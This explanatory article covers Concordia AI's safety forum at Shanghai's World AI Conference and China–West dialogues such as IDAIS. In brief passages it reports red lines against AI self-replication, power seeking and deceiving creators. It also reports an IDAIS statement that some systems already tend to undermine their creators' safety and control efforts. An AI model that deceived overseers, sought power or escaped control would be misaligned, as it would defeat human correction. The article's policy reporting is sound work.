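# The Frontier AI Safety Forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference and China–West Dialogue on AI Risk

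## What the forum is, and the other channels between China and the West

The Frontier AI Safety Forum is a public conference session on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, has hosted it every July since 2024 at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. It was called the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum in 2024, the AI Safety and Governance Forum in 2025, and the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum in 2026. The forum matters for dialogue between China and the West because directors of state-backed Chinese laboratories and professors from Chinese universities speak there on the record about the dangers of AI, alongside Western researchers and policy experts. One such danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop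 an AI system.

### The conference and the host

WAIC is part trade fair and part diplomatic occasion. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), five national ministries, including those for foreign affairs and for science and technology, organise it with the Shanghai government. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 1,568 experts attended the 2026 conference, including 432 foreign guest speakers.

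The conference's political rank has risen since the forum began. Before 2024, no official as senior as the premier had attended, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 conference. Premier Li Qiang attended in 2024 and 2025. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the 2026 conference, which DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists, counts as the ninth annual edition.

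Even so, the forum ranks below the conference's leading official sessions. In 2025 the programme had one main forum and two plenary sessions, which carried the most authority, and more than 100 smaller forums, including Concordia AI's. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance that year and 15 the year before, so its own is not the only one on the subject.

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Tse previously worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor's biography. Concordia AI publishes an English-language newsletter and an annual report on the state of AI safety in China. Tse is an AI Governance Advisor to WAIC and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile by the Centre for the Governance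 of AI, where Tse is a policy affiliate. Tse holds the WAIC role personally, but it gives Concordia AI a standing inside the conference that a visiting foreign institute would lack and, presumably, a reason not to embarrass the conference. This is relevant to the published record of what speakers said at the forum, much of which Concordia AI wrote.

### Where the forum sits among the diplomatic tracks

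Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported the launch of one such dialogue, between China and the United States on AI. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity. Track 2 talks include only private experts and usually take place behind closed doors, so that participants can explore ideas their governments are not ready to voice.

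The first forum was closest to Track 1.5, judging by who attended. Concordia AI recorded that Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai municipal government, gave the opening remarks and that Singapore's Chief AI Officer, Ruimin He, also spoke. Official and private participants are also hard to distinguish on the Chinese side. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank, both sent speakers, and neither is private in the sense that a Western university is.

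The most accurate description of the forum is probably "a public conference session with Track 1.5 attendance", since its format fits none of the tracks well. Speakers gave prepared talks and sat on moderated panels, the day ended with closing remarks and no signed statement, and the host put the recordings on YouTube.

Concordia AI also takes part in closed meetings. The duties of Kwan Yee Ng, one of its managers, include "Track II AI dialogues", according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Alongside WAIC 2025, Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing and two Oxford groups. The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

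Public and closed meetings are useful for different things. When the head of a state-backed laboratory warns on camera of loss of control over AI, foreign readers can check the wording, colleagues in China can see that the subject is acceptable to raise, and anyone can later hold the speaker to the remark. But public speakers have little room to concede a weakness in their own country's policy or try out a compromise, since employers, ministries and journalists may be listening. A closed meeting gives them that room, as well as the hours needed to argue over a text line by line. However, outsiders learn only what the participants choose to publish, and have to rely on the organisers' account for the rest.

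### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known closed channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of invitation-only meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. Four people convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. Yao and Zhang both work in China, so the Chinese side has helped run the series from the start.

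That first meeting took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre. Some accounts say it was at Bletchley Park, probably because they confuse it with the government summit that opened there soon afterwards. The participants called coordinated global action on safety research and governance "critical", and in the IDAIS (2023) statement they asked developers and government agencies to invest more in both.

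The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, produced the text that people in the other channels cite most readily. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, as well as academics. They proposed a set of red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that developers or states agree never to allow. The five lines, taken from the IDAIS statement and from Silicon UK's report of it, are these:

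- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Help with weapons: no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
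- Cyberattacks: no system should have the ability to "autonomously execute cyber attacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its own creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive. Some items are easier to test than others. An evaluator can test by experiment whether a model copies itself, but deciding what counts as "unduly" or "substantially" takes a great deal of judgement. The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a system that can fool its evaluators could pass their tests for the others.

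On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an organiser's account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name their ministries. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to any action.

The third meeting, in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, turned to how states might enforce such lines. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprinted the meeting's three recommendations in full. First, states should create an international body to bring their AI safety authorities together and ensure that each state adopts a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires. Second, developers should have to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. The scientists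 proposed early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that show a model is nearing a line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the design keeps the probability of harm low. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. Finally, the group wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, growing eventually to a third of all spending on AI research and development. Verification here means methods that would let one state check another's claims about its AI systems without seeing everything inside them.

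Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and helped prepare several arms control treaties. In both, eminent scientists from rival countries meet and take proposals home to their governments. IDAIS has not yet matched Pugwash's results, since no state has adopted the Venice scheme. Gardels also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so he has an interest in praising IDAIS.

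IDAIS has met twice since, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. In London the scientists turned to a narrower, more immediate danger. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement, in which they warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Because terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, coordinating against them may be an easier place to start than limiting the two countries' own developers.

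### The AI summit series

The AI summits are Track 1 meetings that companies and researchers also attend. China's role has varied from summit to summit. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a shared need for action on frontier AI safety. A day later, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union in that group, but not China or any Chinese company.

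At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the ministerial statement. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the safety commitments that developers made there. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that seventeen Chinese companies followed in December 2024 with a domestic set of commitments that closely mirrors the Seoul text.

Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit in February 2025. Unusually, China signed the closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the UK declined. Chinese institutions also used the summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition they present as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions,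 and that Beijing's more immediate priority is economic growth through AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, both China and the United States endorsed the closing declaration.

None of the signed declarations is binding, and the later ones moved away from frontier risks towards access and development. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) think the series' long-term effect on policy is limited because it still has only an ad hoc secretariat and each host sets its own agenda. The series' most durable product may be the international scientific report on AI safety, which the UK commissioned from Bengio at Bletchley.

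### The United Nations

The United Nations is the channel Chinese officials favour in public. In October 2023 the Secretary-General appointed 39 experts to the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the law professor Zhang Linghan. In its final report, in September 2024, the group recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly set up both in 2025. The action plan published at WAIC 2025 supported an early start for both, although Concordia AI cautioned that the plan came out under the conference's name and not directly from the central government.

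Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel delivered its first report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, eleven days before WAIC opened. The co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Bengio also takes part in IDAIS, which, unlike the panel, exists largely to make recommendations.

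The Dialogue is the only channel in which all 193 member states have a seat, and this breadth changes the agenda. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Help for developing countries is also a steady theme of Chinese AI diplomacy. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate beyond it so far.

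### People who belong to several channels

No formal agreement ties the forum to IDAIS, the summits or the UN bodies. The connection runs through people.

| Person | The forum | IDAIS | AI summits | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Spoke in 2024 and 2026 | Co-convened the first meeting | Chairs the scientific report | Co-chairs the Scientific Panel |
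| Brian Tse, Concordia AI | Hosts it | Signed the 2025 statement | Attended Bletchley and Seoul | Belonged to the Advisory Body's consultative network |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Spoke in 2024 | Signed in Oxford, Beijing and Venice | | Sat on the Advisory Body |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua University | Spoke in 2024 and 2026 | Signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai | | |
| Robert Trager, University of Oxford | Spoke in 2024 | Signed in Beijing and Venice | Co-wrote the 2026 paper on the series | |

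Some institutions also take part in more than one channel. The closing speaker at the first forum came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted IDAIS in 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager directs, co-hosted the London meeting and joined Concordia AI's closed workshop.

At the Seoul summit, for example, the overlap carried a proposal from a closed meeting of scientists into a Track 1 setting. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited, and Tse used the ministers' session to argue for international red lines, continuous testing for early warning signs, and response protocols agreed in advance. According to Concordia AI's transcript, Tse cited as a model the five Beijing red lines, which the scientists had signed two months earlier.

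The same overlap can make agreement among a few dozen people look like a consensus that several bodies reached separately. When similar language on red lines appears at the forum, in an IDAIS statement and in remarks to ministers, the same people are often repeating what they had already agreed elsewhere.

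## The first forum, July 2024

Concordia AI had run two similar events before the Shanghai forum. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks. The closer precursor was the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Sub-Forum, which Concordia AI chaired in Hong Kong on 9 December 2023. It was part of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which Tsinghua University organised that year with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

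Concordia AI counted thirteen guests in Hong Kong, including representatives of the American developers Anthropic and xAI and of Microsoft Research Asia. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter security as its models become more dangerous. Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua, predicted that aligning a model (getting it to act on human values) would eventually take more computing power than training it, so he wanted more spending on alignment. The panellists strongly agreed that model evaluations matter and that current ones have serious limits.

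The Shanghai forum, held seven months later, kept the name and the interest in evaluations and safety funding. Brian Tse moderated again, Zhou returned as director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Singapore again sent an official, but the American developers did not return.

Concordia AI probably held no session at WAIC before 2024. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, covered three months that included WAIC 2023. It described the Beijing forum at length but mentioned no session in Shanghai. Concordia AI was introducing itself to new readers and would have had good reason to mention one, though the omission isn't proof.

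### The Shanghai Declaration

In 2024 the organisers of WAIC gave it a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. By Concordia AI's count, the share of the conference's forums on safety or governance rose from under 8% in 2023 to 14%. Ministers and other delegates from more than 30 countries held a roundtable. At the opening ceremony, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance.

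The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) is written as a series of things that "we" agree, but it lists no signatories. Its section on safety covers data security and privacy first, then hacking, disinformation and terrorists' use of AI. The declaration encourages countries to set up testing systems based on levels of risk and names the United Nations as the "main channel" for global governance. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, Cai (2024) regards the declaration as an extension of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had introduced the previous October.

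The declaration briefly mentions human supervision of AI but does not refer by name to loss of control, which was one of the main subjects at Concordia AI's forum on 5 July.

### Who came, and who did not

Ten of the speakers came from Western institutions.

| Speaker | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | The international scientific report on AI safety |
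| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | Weaknesses of current safety methods |
| Chris Meserole | Frontier Model Forum | Good practice in evaluations |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Inria and the France AI Commission | France's AI strategy |
| Mark Nitzberg | CHAI, Berkeley | The American approach to governance |
| Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Conditions for international cooperation |
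| Matt Sheehan | Carnegie Endowment | "Safety in parallel" |
| Irene Solaiman | Hugging Face | Openness and safety |
| Robert Trager | University of Oxford | International standards and institutions |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs | Centre for International Governance Innovation, Canada | A framework convention on AI |

Concordia AI's recap lists no American or British official and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Chinese commercial developers were also absent; the Chinese speakers came from universities, state-backed laboratories and a government-affiliated think tank. Varoquaux, who works at a French state research institute and sat on a commission that advised the French government, came closest to representing a Western government. Meserole came closest to representing the American developers, several of which founded the Frontier Model Forum. The speakers could therefore recommend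 practices to companies, but none could commit a frontier developer to adopting them.

Three members of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI spoke: Zhang Linghan, Zeng Yi and Singapore's Ruimin He. Zeng argued that the UN should create a central AI office similar to the EU's. In the opening remarks, Zhuang Mudi of the Shanghai government cited both the Bletchley Declaration and China's own governance initiative.

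### Agreement on the science

The forum had four themes: safety research, safety testing, guidance for developers and policymakers, and international cooperation. Speakers agreed most readily on the first two.

Bengio presented the interim version of the Bletchley scientific report. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, had served as senior advisers on it, and Zhang spoke in the same session. Bengio stressed that current technical methods fall far short of reducing the risks, and called for risk thresholds, early-warning mechanisms and investment in systems that are safe by design. Song explained one shortcoming, that safety training is fragile against adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to make a model misbehave. Song's suggested remedies included activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity as it runs.

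In the discussion that followed, Song and three Chinese researchers agreed that existing alignment techniques cannot ensure that models are safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried most about systems that copy and improve themselves. Song worried about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that start seeking power as a means to some other goal. Both dangers were already on the IDAIS list of red lines. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted ways to detect harmful behaviour from within the model. The four presumably found it easier to agree because the problem is technical and Chinese and American models share it, so nobody was being blamed.

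The Chinese scientists differed on how urgent the risks were. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that at the conference Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, described artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) as a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen, by contrast, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Concordia AI's summary of Gao's talk at the forum covers dangers and remedies but gives no timescale.

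Meserole offered five pieces of practical advice on testing. For example, evaluators should check whether small changes in a prompt change the result, and should test the whole system that people use as well as the model inside it. They should also measure marginal risk, which is how much more harm someone could do with the model than with, say, a web search. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory thought researchers still understand the risks of large models poorly and need more rigorous tools. According to Concordia AI, the panel agreed that existing evaluations are insufficient and ad hoc.

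Meserole also asked for a "shared vocabulary", so that a term such as "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) means the same everywhere. Sheehan points out that the Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, can also mean "security", and that it covers anything from catastrophic risk to the control of politically sensitive content. At the forum, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology presented his institution's AI Safety Benchmark, which mostly covers ethics, data security and content, with a few questions on matters such as whether a model shows hostility to humanity. A Chinese and an American expert can therefore both endorse "safety testing" but have different tests in mind. Concordia AI notes that the Brookings Institution and a Tsinghua centre developed parallel glossaries of AI terms in their own dialogue to address this problem.

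### Risk-based or value-based rules

Speakers agreed less in the session on guidance. Under a risk-based approach, such as the EU's, the law sorts AI systems into tiers and sets stricter rules for the riskier ones. Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, argued that this approach has limits and that China is pursuing a value-based one. Zhang said regulators should separate immediate risks from uncertain future effects, then assess what safe development, services and infrastructure need in the short and long term. China is a "leading follower" in AI, in Zhang's phrase, so its rules have to help the technology grow as well as settle who is legally responsible for harm.

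In this summary, the value-based approach is hard to tell apart from a risk-based one, since separating immediate from uncertain risks is a way of ranking them. Another Chinese participant, Zhang Ya-Qin, recommended tiered governance at the same forum, and the Shanghai Declaration endorsed testing by risk level. The difference may lie more in how much each country prioritizes development than in legal method.

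The Western speakers also presented different approaches. Varoquaux emphasised France's support for open-source AI and said France wants to prevent misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and the concentration of too much power in too few companies. Nitzberg, describing the American approach, argued that people wrongly treat regulation as opposed to innovation and confuse red lines with a pause in development.

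### The 45-degree law and the safety budget

In his closing remarks, Zhou Bowen promoted what Shanghai AI Laboratory calls the "45-degree law", which says that a model's safety should improve at the same rate as its capability, forming a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other. According to Xinhua Silk Road, Zhou said that performance had advanced rapidly while investment in safety lagged far behind. At the forum, his colleague Wang Yingchun described the target as a ratio of roughly one to one.

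The laboratory set out the idea at greater length that December in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which proposed it as a guiding principle for developing trustworthy general AI. The paper allowed some movement around the line and added two kinds of limit: red lines, for which it cited the IDAIS list, and yellow lines, which give earlier warning.

The law is clear as a statement of priorities, and it suits Chinese politics. Sheehan quotes a long-standing party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and Zhou's formula lets a laboratory director call for much more safety work without asking anyone to give up development. But the law is hard to apply as a rule. Safety and capability have no common unit, so nobody can say whether a given model lies on the line, and the forum's own testing panel had just described the available measurements as ad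 hoc. Taken strictly, the law would also require a developer to slow down whenever its safety work stalled, which is a far more demanding commitment than spending more on safety.

A fixed share of research spending is easier to check. Zhang Ya-Qin proposed devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. In an October 2023 paper, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and others had already called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But without an agreed definition of safety work, a company could reach 10% by counting content filtering or ordinary debugging, and learn nothing about loss of control.

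### The official talks of May 2024

By the time of the forum, the American and Chinese governments had met once to discuss AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to bring their experts together, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as observers had expected.

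The two governments' accounts show what each wanted to talk about. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) calls the discussion "candid and constructive" and reports that the American side raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), puts more weight on a leading role for the UN and records a stern protest at American restrictions on China's AI sector. Two technology officials, from the National Security Council and the State Department, led the American delegation, while the Chinese chair ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Washington had probably prepared to discuss technical risk, and Beijing to discuss the whole U.S.-China relationship.

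At the forum, Cuéllar and Xue Lan both acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from the talks. Cuéllar thought both countries had an interest in sharing best practices on safety and evaluation. Xue stressed that China was open to working with every country, wanted a place in global discussions and would include others in its own initiatives. Both saw value in meetings of experts outside government channels. *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (Xu and Sun, 2024) had made a similar case the month before. Expert channels then became more important because no second official round followed for at least two years. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* still described Geneva as the only official round.

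### Safety in parallel

On the last panel, Sheehan argued for an approach that experts should take while governments cannot agree. Sheehan called it "safety in parallel", as opposed to "safety by agreement", and has since developed the idea in print.

In 2024, Sheehan considered binding agreements between the United States and China a long shot because each government distrusts the other's motives and, if very powerful AI is near, will feel great pressure to build it first. But each country has a reason to make its own AI safe even without an agreement, since an AI system that escapes control endangers the country that built it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) concludes that the most important decisions will be made within each country, out of self-interest and regardless of what the other does.

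Dialogue then has two uses. The first is to make each side better at safety. A state would want even its adversary to have some safety techniques, and Sheehan cites the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want rivals to adopt it. The second use is to help each side learn what the other is doing about safety. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume there are none and race harder. Experts who talk at length can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, even if they cannot verify a promise.

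Neither side should therefore trade safety measures for concessions. If China offered safety measures in return for looser controls on chip exports, Sheehan would expect the measures to be half-hearted and would walk away. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also holds that neither country should make its safety steps depend on a concession from the other. At the forum, Sheehan presented talks between technical and policy experts as the first stage, one that could prepare for a high-level agreement later.

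An obvious objection to parallel measures is that they bind nobody. Cass-Beggs had argued for binding rules the day before, on a panel with Sheehan at Tsinghua's WAIC forum. According to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), Cass-Beggs wanted the UN to introduce globally binding agreements so that some countries could not undermine others. Sheehan replied, in effect, that countries have to sort out AI governance at home first.

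The objection is strongest where safety requires large sacrifices. Self-interest is enough to make a developer test for a dangerous flaw if the test takes little effort and the flaw would hurt its own country. It is a much weaker reason to delay a powerful model for six months, because the developer's country bears all the losses from the delay while its rival shares the benefit and may take the lead. Mutual awareness could make this worse if one side learns that the other is neglecting safety. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient", and treats binding agreements as a bonus if they become possible.

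Two other speakers suggested ways to move from voluntary measures to firmer ones. Cass-Beggs proposed a framework convention in which states would first agree on broad principles and then negotiate specific protocols as the technology changed. Trager proposed international safety standards with a reporting regime that would give countries an incentive to adopt them.

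## The forums of 2025 and 2026

Concordia AI held its second forum, a full-day event, at WAIC 2025, which ran from 26 to 28 July. Speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Concordia AI gave the forum only a few lines in its newsletter on the week, promised a full summary later, and wrote mostly about other organisations' events. Some of these had the same speakers as the forum, so they are easy to confuse with it.

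| Event in July 2025 | When | Organiser | Concordia AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Governance Forum | During WAIC | Concordia AI | Host |
| Fourth IDAIS meeting (closed) | 22–25 July | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Brian Tse took part and signed the statement |
| Development and Safety Plenary | 26 July | CnAISDA | None recorded |
| Scientific Frontiers Plenary | 26 July | Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | Co-wrote a risk framework that the laboratory presented |
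| Geoffrey Hinton's meetings with officials | Before and during WAIC | Chinese officials | None recorded |
| Workshop on early warning and crisis coordination (closed) | Alongside WAIC | Concordia AI with Carnegie, Oxford and Tsinghua bodies | Co-host |

Only the first event was the forum itself. The two plenaries were part of WAIC's official programme, and the rest took place on the sidelines because so many experts were already in Shanghai.

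### The Shanghai statement on deception

The fourth IDAIS meeting dealt with deception by AI systems and the possibility that such systems escape human control. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the participants made three demands in their statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus:

- Developers of advanced models should have to provide assurance of safety, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming, and monitoring both before and after release.
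- The international community should set red lines that can be verified, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
- Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on safeguards added later.

The first two demands largely repeat what the scientists had asked for in Venice. Their description of the danger changed more. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the Beijing text of March 2024, treated deception as something no AI system should be able to do. The Venice statement, which Gardels quotes, placed the arrival of AI that surpasses human intelligence in "the coming decades", though it added that many experts thought this imminent. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to keep them safe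 and under control.

"Propensity" is a bolder claim than capability. An evaluator can show that a model is capable of deception by instructing it to deceive, but showing a propensity requires finding that it deceives without being told to. The signatories supported the claim with examples and case studies. They were more cautious about the worst outcome, warning that future systems "may" deceive people and escape control.

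Thirty-two people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Bengio took part remotely, according to *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025). Few signatories worked for developers. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI. Two signatories came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Their participation probably matters more for Chinese policy, because CAICT helps write standards and promotes the voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies sign.

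Zhou Bowen attended the meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but his name is not on the list of signatories. Two of the laboratory's research scientists signed. Zhou may have preferred not to commit a state-backed institution to a text calling for new international controls.

Afterwards the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as they had with the red lines in Beijing. IDAIS does not name the officials or report how they responded.

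### Hinton's meetings and the closed workshop

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, was apparently visiting China for the first time. Before WAIC opened, Hinton, Yao, Eric Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Craig Mundie (a former Microsoft executive) met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining. Chen sits on the Politburo, which comprises the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology.

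The official accounts of both meetings are general. Chen said that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety, and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Hinton told Long that AI must remain under human control. Hinton's public speeches that week concentrated on loss of control, so Concordia AI thinks he probably raised it in private too, but neither account specifies which risks were discussed. The meetings show that senior officials were willing to be seen discussing AI safety with Hinton, but they don't establish that the officials' views changed.

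Hinton's best-known public appearance that week, a conversation with Zhou, was also separate from Concordia AI's forum. It took place at the Scientific Frontiers Plenary, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025).

The closed workshop that Concordia AI co-hosted covered a more practical subject, how countries could detect dangerous developments in advanced AI early and coordinate in a crisis. Participants came from China, elsewhere in Asia, Europe, and North and South America, and some worked in industry or international organisations. Crisis coordination requires less trust than arms control because two governments can agree on whom to call after an incident without revealing much about their models or accepting limits on them.

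### CnAISDA's plenary

WAIC 2025 was the first edition to devote a main forum or plenary explicitly to AI safety. CnAISDA organised the forum, its first major public activity since launching at the Paris summit. The association's founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's main economic planning agency, told the plenary that these institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

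CnAISDA also used the plenary to release a revised version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Five more companies joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. A new commitment asked signatories to take part in international dialogue on AI safety and share good practice. Another commitment now covered preventing risks "in frontier fields", but the drafters did not define those risks and removed the earlier references to agents and robots. The broader wording made it harder to tell whether a company had kept its promise. AI Frontiers also notes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, was absent from the second round.

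### Who was missing in 2025

The American government and most American AI laboratories appear to have stayed away from WAIC 2025. Concordia AI names no serving American official in its long account of the week, and the Americans it names were mostly professors, such as Russell, or former executives, such as Schmidt and Mundie. Schmidt proposed red lines and personnel exchanges in a public conversation with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive.

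IDAIS partly made up for the laboratories' absence, since an Anthropic employee signed its statement. A researcher can sign in a personal capacity at a closed meeting of scientists more easily than a company can send a delegation to a Chinese government-backed conference. But such a signature has limited significance because it does not bind the signatory's employer.

### The renamed forum of July 2026

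A year later WAIC was larger, with Xi Jinping as its keynote speaker. The Shanghai Municipal Government counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. There were nearly 160 forums, so Concordia AI's had more competition for attention than in either earlier year. Relations with Washington were tense, and DigiChina describes the period before the conference as one of "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures" aimed at frontier models.

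Concordia AI held the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum on the morning of 19 July. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, by 王 and 高 (2026) for the state broadcaster's news service, lists its three themes as monitoring frontier AI risks, loss of control over agents and how to manage the resulting emergencies, and frontier risk management from a global perspective. The best-known speakers were Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, and Alondra Nelson, an American scholar who led the White House science office under President Biden.

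王 and 高 wrote that more than 20 experts and decision-makers gathered at the venue. However, their report was published at 11:04 that morning and contains no quotations, so they probably relied on the programme, and the report is weak evidence of who attended in person. Bengio, for example, had addressed another WAIC session by video two days earlier and may well have done the same at the forum.

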